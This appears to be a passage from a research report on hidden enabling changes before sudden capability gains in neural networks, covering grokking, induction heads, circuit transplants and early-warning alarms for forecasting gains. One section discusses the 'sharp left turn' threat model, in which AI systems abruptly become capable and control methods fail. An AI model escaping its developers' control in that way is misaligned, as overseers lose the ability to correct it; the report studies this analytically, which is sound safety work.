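The rotation circuit, a group of weights that together carry out one method, developed over about 8,000 steps while the test score barely moved. The visible gain came during clean-up, when the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. The circuit's growth was therefore the enabling change, and clean-up is the nearest equivalent of actualization.

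Weight decay helps explain this order. Once the network has memorised the training data, the training loss is close to zero and barely changes the weights. Weight decay continues to shrink them, which favours whichever method gets the same answers with smaller weights, in this case rotation. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on this task without weight decay or some other restraint on the network. But Power and colleagues had turned weight decay off in their million-step run, so something else can also cause grokking, perhaps the noise from training on small batches.

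These measures support the claim that researchers can find enabling changes after a sudden gain, but nobody could have calculated them before knowing which frequencies the network would use. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the gain would come, and others have since worked on that problem.

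### Later work on grokking

Later experiments strengthened the idea that two methods compete inside the network. In 2023 Varma and colleagues proposed that memorising and generalising circuits differ in how efficiently they use weight, and that the balance between them depends on the amount of training data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the researchers used this explanation to predict two effects, then confirmed both. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data, much as evolving populations can lose abilities they have gained. In semi-grokking, a network generalises late and only partly.

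Grokking also occurs without a transformer or a rotation circuit. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other standard statistical models. They suggest that it may occur in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, May 2026) gives the most general recent account. It divides a network into an encoder and a readout. The encoder converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the readout, the final layer, converts that representation into scores for the possible answers. An earlier theory held that the representation hardly changes at first, while the readout memorises, and that grokking begins when the network switches to learning a better representation. Chou and colleagues tested whether this switch occurs.

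The main measure treats the representations of all inputs with the same answer as a cloud of points. It is the smallest number of random directions onto which the clouds can be projected and still be separable at least half the time. A lower number means a better representation. This measure doesn't require knowing what algorithm the network will learn, so it works for modular addition, sparse parity and a task about rearranging objects.

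In every combination of task and network, the representation improved before test accuracy began to rise. This early period accounted for roughly 20% to 80% of the representation's total improvement on training inputs and 5% to 50% on test inputs. This is good evidence against a strict switch, in which the representation would start improving only when accuracy did. However, some networks made little hidden progress, with about 95% of the improvement on test inputs coming during or after the visible gain.

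Meanwhile the readout was adapting to the training examples. Chou and colleagues found that training pushed it in a direction that suited those examples much better than unseen ones. This gap was largest around the time training accuracy reached 100%, and faded as grokking finished. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

Chou and colleagues also reinterpret a well-known example from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022). *Omnigrok* reported grokking on images of handwritten digits, in a network whose initial weights were multiplied by more than four and which was trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Test accuracy rose late and ended at about 80%, although a much simpler method reaches nearly 98% on the same task. Chou and colleagues found that the network's representation got worse during the plateau. With ordinary initial weights and the full set of images,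 the delay disappeared. Similar accuracy curves can therefore come from a network that is slowly building a solution and from one that poor training settings are holding back.

### Blind mutations and directed gradients

One objection to comparing these cases with evolution is that mutations arise whether or not they are useful, while a gradient pushes the network towards a solution throughout training. A population can also lose an enabling mutation, as the citrate population nearly lost the one in *gltA*. In sparse parity, by contrast, every step tends to strengthen the right weights, even though the improvement is too small to show in the error.

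This objection is largely right about sparse parity, but it overstates what a gradient does in general. A gradient gives the direction that lowers the loss from the network's current position, and that direction may lead to a different solution first, as it led to memorisation in grokking. The signal can also be too weak to use. With n = 50 bits, of which k = 10 matter, nᵏ is about 10¹⁷, and a training run of any practical length would be close to a blind search.

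Several parts of the biological model carry over to these networks. The networks undergo enabling changes that an ordinary score can miss. Researchers can identify these changes by removing them and observing the effect, as Nanda and colleagues did with the five frequencies. An ability can also be present but masked, and a test that removes the obstacle can expose it early. Restricted loss is such a test for networks, much as starving the bacteria was for citrate use.

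The comparison with biological evolution works less well for the role of chance. A single network has no rival lineages that could drive out a promising one, although later training can overwrite what it has learned. Neither gain depended on one rare final event. The enabling change developed gradually across many weights, so the model of separate steps at constant rates describes it poorly. Forecasters should have an easier task than biologists because a directed process leaves a trend to measure, but they still need to know which quantity to track.

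### Can human evolution predict jumps in AI?

Some writers expect a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become capable across many fields and the methods that kept them under control stop working. As evidence, they point out that human abilities took off within a tiny part of evolutionary time. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this takeoff has no bearing on AI because its cause was peculiar to evolution.

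Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Other animals passed on their genes, but what each individual had learned was lost when it died. Culture let humans pass on some of their learning too. Even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, and the takeoff came when their learning began to accumulate across generations.

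In this report's terms, Pope accepts that a very large enabling change preceded the human takeoff but denies that AI has a comparable one. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, and do not discard billions of steps of learning for every step they keep. Each leading model also uses several times more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of earlier training would bring only a modest gain. Pope still thinks rapid progress is possible if AI systems contribute to AI research or gather their own training data. The self-modifying agents described earlier are small examples of AI systems contributing to AI research.

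Critics dispute the history, pointing out that many animals learn from their parents by imitation. Passing on knowledge was therefore not new with humans, and it did not produce a takeoff in other species. Something else may have been decisive, such as language, larger social groups or the start of cultural evolution as a process of its own. A defender of Pope can answer that knowledge has to accumulate over generations to matter, and that human culture is exceptional in this respect. But this makes the explanation less simple, because it must also explain why accumulation began.

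Critics also argue that the human takeoff must be some evidence for jumps in AI, because everyone would expect fewer jumps if human abilities had risen gradually. Pope holds that the cultural bottleneck made a human takeoff predictable without any general tendency towards jumps, in which case observing the takeoff leaves the odds of such a tendency unchanged. But suppose someone gives Pope's explanation a 50% chance of being right, and thinks a takeoff would otherwise have required a general tendency. Observing the takeoff then doubles the odds of that tendency. Since the causes of the human takeoff are still uncertain, "no evidence" is too strong, although the evidence is weak.

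In his 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is not a great analogy but keeps part of the concern. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains, by continuing to learn on their own. Byrnes replaces evolution with an imagined designer who sets up humanity and then leaves for 100,000 years. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* takes this to mean that the danger comes from how long a system learns without close supervision. That concern does not depend on wasted generations and would apply to an AI system that kept learning after its developers had stopped testing it.

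## How language models acquire the ability to copy a pattern

A language model learns many skills at once from ordinary text, so it can gain one suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly. But copying a pattern from earlier in the text is useful so often that the average loss falls noticeably faster when a model learns to do it. This ability also depends on a small circuit whose parts researchers can supply, block or move between networks, so they can test whether earlier changes inside a model cause a later gain.

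### Two heads that copy together

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention is the step that passes information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns shares to that token and the ones before it. These shares add up to 100% and are called the head's attention pattern. The head then adds information from those tokens to the current token's list, in proportion to their shares. The network calculates the shares by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each of those tokens. A closer match gives a larger share.

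Copying a pattern takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A appears again. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so B carries a record of A. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer attends to B because B carries that record, and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any two tokens, even a pair that never appeared together in training.

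Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that models gain this ability abruptly. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower their loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4, so the typical probability of the correct token was then about 1.5 times as high at the later position. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never made this gain.

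The change also caused new mistakes. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

### Supplying part of the circuit in advance

The shared timing does not prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a third change, such as learning to combine the work of different layers, could have produced both. When they removed induction heads from small trained models, the models lost much of their ability to use earlier text. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing a head from a trained model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint.

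The attention heads that copy patterns in a trained model may not be the ones that first produced the ability. In three fairly small language models, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that the original and final circuits shared only about a third of their heads.

A stronger test changes the network before training begins. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

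key used for token j = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Copying a pattern normally takes two layers of attention. A previous-token head in the first layer records which token came before each position, and a head in a later layer uses that record to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested the importance of the first step by changing the model so that each token's attention key was blended with the key of the token before it, in a proportion learned during training. The blend does the previous-token head's job, so a single layer is enough for copying. With this change, one-layer models gained the ability to use earlier text, and deeper models gained it sooner than usual. This is good evidence that the previous-token step is an enabling condition.

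*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that previous-token heads usually form first. They may form first because they have other uses. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they help to assemble words from their pieces. Similarly, the *gltA* mutation in the citrate experiment spread because it helped the bacteria use a food other than citrate.

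The plateau has other causes besides the previous-token step. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers on a small matching task. The network received two pictures of handwritten characters, each with a random label, and had to give the label of a third picture that matched one of them. For a long time the network chose between the two labels at random, so its accuracy stayed at 50%, and then accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

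The researchers then held parts of the circuit at their finished state throughout training. When they supplied a perfect previous-token pattern, the loss still fell abruptly. When they supplied everything the first layer had to do, the fall took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they also supplied the matching step, leaving the network to learn only how to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

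Singh and colleagues explain this with a model in which three quantities multiply. If the product abc should equal 1, training changes a at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) × bc

When all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as high. Each part therefore improves slowly until the others have improved, much as the weights did in the sparse parity task. The gain can be sudden without a single late step causing it, so the distinction between enabling and actualizing changes is less clear here than in the bacteria.

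### The same ability at different times

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied how much the timing of such gains depends on chance. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with many saved checkpoints. They studied models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size.

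The main task was to repeat a string of numbers. A model passed if its most probable next token was the correct one. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes passed by the end of training, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size gained the ability at very different times, and larger models gained it earlier on average. Training only one model of each size could therefore be misleading about when the ability appears, or suggest that models of a certain size cannot learn the task. Results from different random seeds can also form two separate groups, which matters when researchers compare model sizes.

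Three other tasks gave similar results: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and predicting "Mary" instead of "John" in a sentence where John gives something to Mary. Even at around 124 million parameters, most seeds failed the last task.

The probability of the correct token also rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so the pass mark did not create the jump. However, most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, which is almost as long as the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. A rise that looks instantaneous could have been gradual within that interval.

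Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different times. In seven of the 410-million-parameter models, Baherwani and colleagues identified the 16 most important heads for each of several copying prompts. On average, two prompts shared six of these heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The models therefore used some of the same heads for different prompts, but no single change gave them the ability to copy.

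### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the models had lacked the right attention patterns. They ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that passed a task and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded version, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They repeated this for every head. Replacing the patterns of the 16 heads where this had helped most, all at once, restored most of the missing performance.

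The analysis left out attention sinks, which are heads that increasingly attend to the first token regardless of the current token. The remaining heads often had understandable patterns. In the number task, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. In the sentence about John and Mary, a head that had given John a large share of its attention switched almost entirely to Mary.

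The earlier checkpoint could therefore already produce the right answer once its heads took information from the right tokens. It had a mechanism for turning that information into a prediction, which was an enabling condition that the test score had not shown. The new attention patterns are the closest thing here to an actualizing change.

The experiment resembles inserting the *citT* mutation into the last strain before the gain, but it transfers less. An inserted gene keeps working and passes to the cell's descendants, while the recorded attention pattern applies to only one prompt. In the number task, the later checkpoint has already found the number to copy, and the recorded pattern points to it, so the earlier checkpoint doesn't have to find it. Because a head's pattern depends on the layers below it, the recorded pattern may also include the effects of other changes. The test shows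 that drawing on the wrong tokens was the immediate obstacle, but it does not explain how the network learned to find the right ones.

Since the two checkpoints are adjacent, the test also cannot show when the rest of the mechanism became ready. Leon and colleagues inserted the citrate mutation into strains from throughout the experiment and found that its effect first fell and then rose. A similar series of transplants into earlier checkpoints could show whether a model's readiness built up gradually, increased in steps or was there almost from the start. The difference matters for forecasting because only a gradual or stepwise rise gives advance warning.

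Baherwani and colleagues intervened during training in artificial tasks where they knew the right attention pattern. One task combined 16 parity problems, each depending on eight bits drawn from the same 16. A transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but solved the task in under 1,000 when the researchers pushed its attention towards the right bits. In another task, the plateau was longer for longer inputs, but with the same kind of push it lasted only about 100 steps at every length. This is stronger evidence that the search for the right pattern delays learning, although the rest of each task was fairly easy. It is unknown whether the same is true of more advanced abilities or of models with billions of parameters.

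### Grafting the circuit into an untrained network

Şahin and colleagues tried a transplant between checkpoints much further apart. They took the output of a layer with previous-token heads after 5,000 steps of training and put it into the same network before any training. If the later layers had been ready to use this information, some of their heads should have started to behave like induction heads. The strongest score for this behaviour rose only from 0.076 to 0.122, where 1 would be perfect, so the previous-token step was of little use without the rest of the circuit.

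In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) came closer to the genetic experiment by copying weights from one network into another, where they remain and can change with further training. They trained a donor network on 100 million words of English and reset the parts tied to its vocabulary. They then copied selected parts of the donor into an untrained network and trained that network on 30 million words of different text. They also did the reverse, replacing the same parts of the donor with random weights before the second round of training.

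The complete donor reached a perplexity of about 71, compared with 88 for a network that started from random weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make prediction as hard as it is for the network. The table gives the share of this improvement that each network achieved.

| Parts of the donor | Copied into an untrained network | Replaced with random weights in the donor |
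|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer and all six of these heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| The six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

The first layer is a clear example of an enabling condition. It did little by itself, but the six circuit heads contributed much more with it than without it. Among other things, it adds a constant signal to every token, which later heads use to find the previous position.

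Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand to check that the graft was not carrying knowledge of English. They used measurements from the donor but none of its weights, and the resulting network did as well as the complete donor.

The head start from the best English donor shrank from a 45% lower perplexity after 10 million words of further training to a difference of about 1% after 300 million words. By then, the network without a donor had formed its own induction heads. For an ability that nearly every network learns, an enabling change may affect only when the gain comes. Too little early training could make performance worse: donors trained on one million words of English, German or Turkish raised perplexity by 24% to 51% after 10 or 30 million further words. This may be a case of anti-potentiation, but nobody has explained it.

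It is less clear whether artificial data can prepare a network to copy. Fittschen and colleagues found that early training on sequences of matching brackets did not make induction heads form sooner. In a smaller experiment with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues found that networks given similar training learned to repeat a word sooner.

### Suppressing an early grammatical structure

Researchers can also test whether a change enables a later gain by preventing the change. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Early in training, some of BERT's heads abruptly begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

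The researchers added a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative one encourages it. Each version was trained with three random seeds, and the versions were compared after 100,000 steps.

| Grammatical attention structure | Grammar test accuracy | Loss on missing words |
|---|---|---|
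| Left alone | 74% | 1.77 |
| Encouraged throughout | 74% | 2.39 |
| Suppressed throughout | 67% | 2.02 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 75% | 1.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout weakened the later ability, as expected if the structure enables it. The model still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it learned a good deal of grammar in other ways. The lower score could also mean that the model needs this kind of attention during the test, whether or not it helped the model learn grammar earlier.

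Suppressing the structure temporarily helps to separate these possibilities. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty early, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. When they lifted it after about 6,000 steps, the model had begun to adopt a different strategy, and the structure never showed its usual sharp rise. The model also became worse at filling in missing words. The delay had changed what the model could learn later, much as a population that takes one route to higher fitness can lose access to another. Lifting the penalty while the model was adopting the other strategy gave the worst results.

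Encouraging more of the structure left the grammar score unchanged and made the model worse at its main task. The strength of the structure also did not predict ability across ordinary runs with different seeds. An early change can therefore be important for learning but a poor predictor of how well a particular model will do.

### Training without credit for copying

Researchers can also change when a circuit forms by changing the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a three-million-parameter model by giving some tokens more or less influence on training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that adding weight to repeated patterns between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, produced a rapid rise. The runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so the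 differences came from the timing of the extra weight.

Şahin and colleagues used a similar method to test whether the jump in copying enables other abilities. Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads might account for most of what models learn from the text in their context. Şahin and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters and left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying (31.7% of the total). The resulting model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences, and the usual abrupt change disappeared. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

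The models still learned from examples when they could not copy the answer. One task gives the capitals of Greece and China and asks for the capital of Egypt. Across 34 tasks of this kind, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model did better, with 22.1% against the ordinary model's 15.1%. Both models began to acquire these abilities at about the same time.

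This wider ability therefore does not require the jump in copying, even though the two had seemed to appear together. Some weaker copying remained and may have helped. But in a stricter version, which cut copying by 89%, the altered model still did better than the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they clearly differed.

The original measure made the connection look closer than it was. It compares the loss at two positions in ordinary text, where many tokens repeat earlier patterns, so it mostly measures copying. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only for tokens that a model could not have copied, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump.

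## Alarms that try to predict a gain before it happens

Previous-token heads usually form before a language model learns to copy, so watching for them during training might let a researcher predict when copying will appear. But researchers found most other enabling changes only after the gain had happened.

### What a fair test requires

An alarm is a rule that goes off when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, explains how to score one. The researcher should first define the event as reaching a fixed level, such as 99% test accuracy. Howe twice used half of a run's own maximum instead, which proved fragile because a single stray reading can change the maximum.

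The researcher then measures the alarm's lead time, which is the interval between the alarm and the event, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm goes off anyway. Both are needed because a rule that always goes off at the first step has the longest possible lead time but a false-alarm rate of 100%. A forecast of the date also needs a stated uncertainty, such as an interval that should contain the event nine times out of ten. Finally, the researcher fixes every threshold and then scores the alarm once on fresh runs. Otherwise, the researcher could easily keep adjusting the rule until it fits runs whose outcomes are already known.

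Researchers testing an alarm can easily leave out the runs that never gain the ability. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare this omission to mistaking the small chance that a random innocent person fits a detailed description for the chance that a person who fits it is innocent. Suppose that 10 out of 100 training runs gain an ability, and that an alarm goes off in 90% of those and in 20% of the rest. It will go off correctly 9 times and falsely 18 times, so it is right only a third of the time it goes off. A researcher who examined only the 10 runs that gained the ability would miss the false alarms and think the alarm excellent.

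A lower threshold catches more gains but also raises more false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting this trade-off to find out whether the data are good enough for a warning signal.

### Slowing recovery before a tipping point

The best-known general theory of early warning comes from physics and ecology. Suppose a lake or an animal population stays near a stable state, and x is its distance from that state. Disturbances push it away, and it returns at a rate λ:

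dx/dt = −λx + noise

A disturbance takes about 1/λ to fade. If outside conditions slowly reduce λ towards zero, the state gets closer to losing its stability and recovery takes longer. Researchers call this critical slowing down. The effects of successive disturbances accumulate, so the variance of x grows in proportion to 1/λ. Successive measurements also become more alike, with a correlation of e^(−λΔt) between measurements a time Δt apart. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation between measurements one day apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

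The theory covers only jumps in which a state gradually loses its stability. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes three other kinds. A large random fluctuation can carry a system out of a state that is still stable, conditions can change faster than the system can follow, or a single shock can push it into a new state. None of these requires λ to approach zero, so recovery need not slow down. A population that needs one extremely rare mutation resembles the first case, and slowing recovery would not reveal when the mutation is coming.

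Chance jumps can look predictable in past records. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) points out that when a system moves unusually far from its usual state by chance, its variance rises whether or not it then jumps. Researchers who select records because they ended in a jump will therefore tend to find an apparent warning in them.

The signal can also appear when no jump is near. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, collect cases where recovery slows before a smooth change, and others where variance falls before a collapse. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, give a more extreme example with two linked variables, where disturbances grow for a while before they fade. Strengthening this effect raised the variance about a thousandfold and the correlation between successive measurements to 0.9997,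 although the underlying recovery rates did not change.

Even where the theory applies, the signal may have little practical use. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed models of honeybee colonies and found that recovery should slow before a colony collapses. The expected trends appeared in temperature records from real hives, but they barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still a weak one.

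It is unclear how well the theory fits neural networks. In sparse parity, the relevant weights grow throughout the plateau, so the network has no stable state to lose. Researchers therefore have to test whether an alarm based on slowing recovery works for each kind of gain.

### Signs that a network will grok

The idea inspired one of the first attempts to predict grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. The computer scientist Irina Rish said in *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that the intuition came from physics, climate and epileptic seizures, where some quantity tends to vary widely and oscillate before a major transition. The evidence on seizures is mixed at best. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) did not find that the brain recovers more slowly from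 disturbances before a seizure.

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues in Rish's group (2023) trained small transformers on arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps and compared this with accuracy on held-out examples after 10,000 steps. The two measures had similar patterns across the settings. Researchers could use the early oscillations to save computation by stopping unpromising runs, but the oscillations predict only whether a network will generalise, not when. The group also counted every network that generalised as grokking, even if it did so without much delay.

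In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) measured synergy among a network's neurons, which is the information that a group of neurons carries together beyond what its members carry separately. Synergy peaked early in networks that later grokked, and was lower in networks whose weight decay was too strong for them to grok. The result is preliminary because they used five seeds per setting, and they call for statistical tests on more models. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived spectral signals, which summarise a system by the eigenvalues of a matrix, for four kinds of transition in training. According to Howe, they gave no lead times or false-alarm rates.

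Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reported lead times for a signal that measures how much the result of two training steps, each on a different batch of examples, depends on their order. The signal rose before the gain in 11 of the 12 networks that learned to translate short commands into actions, and in all 15 that learned to track how deeply brackets are nested. Changes to training that strengthened the signal also made grokking come sooner, by about 32% on the first task and 50% on the second.

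Only two of the 29 runs in these experiments failed to grok, which is too few to measure the false alarm rate. Xu's fitted formula for the command task also predicts timing poorly. It sets the lead at 0.149 times the grokking step raised to the power 1.18, so the lead is longer than the run itself for any run that takes more than about 39,000 steps. The slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) came closer to a fair test in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked a network's confidence in the right answers to 100 fixed examples and checked how well a simple linear rule described the changes in that confidence over a short window. Their alarm went off when the rule's error stayed above ten times its usual level for two windows in a row.

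On 17 fresh runs, of which five grokked, the signal had an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The alarm did much less well. It went off in time in four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps (95% interval 142 to 2,426), but it also went off in six of the 12 that didn't. An alarm therefore raised the estimated chance of grokking only from 29% to 40%. On another set of seeds, the same rule caught none of the runs that grokked.

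Howe's claim that no earlier work scored its indicators as forecasts is a little too strong. Wang and colleagues had reported lead times and false alarms together two months before, though they did not forecast a date for each run.

### Forecasting when copying will appear

Howe, working alone with small models, did try to predict such dates. In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. They learned an invented language in which each token depended on the one before it and some passages repeated earlier ones. Another 15 networks could not learn to copy, because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer.

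The event was a copying advantage of at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. An advantage of 2 nats means that repetition made the correct token roughly seven times as probable. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10.

All 30 networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Their alarms went off in almost the same order as they learned, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarms went off a median of 975 steps before the networks learned to copy, about 15% of the time needed to learn. The alarm did not go off in any of the blocked networks.

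Howe compared this alarm with one based on training loss, with its threshold optimized in hindsight. The loss alarm ranked the runs equally well, also with a correlation of 0.977, but it was detecting the gain as it happened. Its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps after the event. Howe had planned to compare the alarms by rank correlation alone, which would have shown a tie, and now recommends always reporting correlation and lead together.

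Copying appeared 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, a nearly constant gap. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and copying appeared within it in all 15 of the other runs. Without the alarm, a forecaster could only have narrowed the timing to a range of about 1,750 steps.

### Fresh runs and public models

Howe then fixed the rule and scored it once on each of two new sets of runs.

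| Fresh runs | Events inside the forecast interval | False alarms in blocked runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 steps |
| Different invented language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 steps |

These are good results, but neither change much affected how fast the networks learned. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and event became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size (the number of examples per training step) made it 2.35 times as long. A forecast that the event would come 975 steps after the alarm would have been wrong in both cases.

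Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm tended to go off about 84% of the way to the event. A proportional rule, that the event comes at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, should therefore work at any speed. The rule succeeded in all five fresh runs at a new learning rate, but it is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the predicted interval is about 1,400 steps wide, not much narrower than the spread of the original 30 events. Nobody has explained why the fraction is 84%, and it may differ for other abilities.

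Howe also examined saved checkpoints of public language models. In the Pythia models, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, but the models still barely copied. By the next checkpoint Howe examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they copied well. OLMo-2, from the research institute AllenAI, had a previous-token head after one billion tokens but did not yet copy. The previous-token head came before copying in all seven sets of checkpoints, so this order is not limited to the invented languages.

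These checkpoints can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because Howe had only one run of each kind and all the Pythia models began to copy at the same checkpoint. The ten-seed Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used would help with the lack of repeated runs, but their checkpoints are also too far apart to time such a quick change.

### When the precursor has another use

The alarm gave no false positives in the first experiments, partly because the language was so simple. When the text had no repetition, a previous-token head did not help to predict the next token, so it did not form. Howe therefore designed a language in which knowing the previous token helped even without repetition, and trained ten networks on it that could not learn to copy. The alarm went off falsely in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

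An enabling change that spreads for another reason can spread even if the later ability never follows. A biologist who treated the *gltA* mutation, which helped the bacteria eat acetate, as an alarm for citrate use would have faced the same problem. Previous-token heads seem to have other uses in ordinary language too, so it probably resembles the second invented language more than the first. The alarm's clean record in the simple language is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on real text.

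Howe repaired the alarm by combining two signals. It now goes off only if the previous-token head is present and the network's behaviour also shows a slight early sign of copying. Each signal alone gave false alarms, but the combination gave none in the ten blocked networks. In ten networks that could learn to copy, it correctly predicted the order in which they did so, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen this combination before seeing the results.

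Across all the experiments, Howe counts no false alarms from the appropriate alarm in 33 blocked networks, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. With the second signal added, the alarm detects a weak form of the ability itself, like a test for weak citrate users. This warning is useful, but it comes later than one based only on the enabling change.

### Alarms that fail when training changes

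Howe had tested alarms on 466 grokking runs before the copying experiments, and the results were mostly discouraging. One alarm, for networks that classify images of digits, combined several measurements, including the total size of the weights. On runs like those used to build it, its median warning was 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before the gain, and its false-alarm rate was at most 5%.

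Howe then tested the alarm on runs that held the size of the weights at a level where ordinary networks never generalise. These networks generalised anyway, and the alarm gave almost no useful warning. The new conditions disrupted the measurements that had prevented false alarms under ordinary training. A simpler alarm, based only on what the network had learned, still gave thousands of steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms when blocked networks resembled successful ones.

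Howe got around this by combining the simpler alarm with a range of weight sizes taken from earlier experiments on how weight size affects grokking. The combined alarm gave a median warning of 12,400 steps under the changed conditions. This fix depends on knowing why the gain happens, and thresholds fitted to one type of task failed on the other.

Two other attempts failed. For some arithmetic tasks, no alarm kept its false alarm rate below 5%, because blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before their gain. A spectral signal that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning produced false alarms on fresh runs, because it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training. This is a reason for caution about other spectral signals that nobody has tested on blocked runs.

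### Detecting a change is not predicting it

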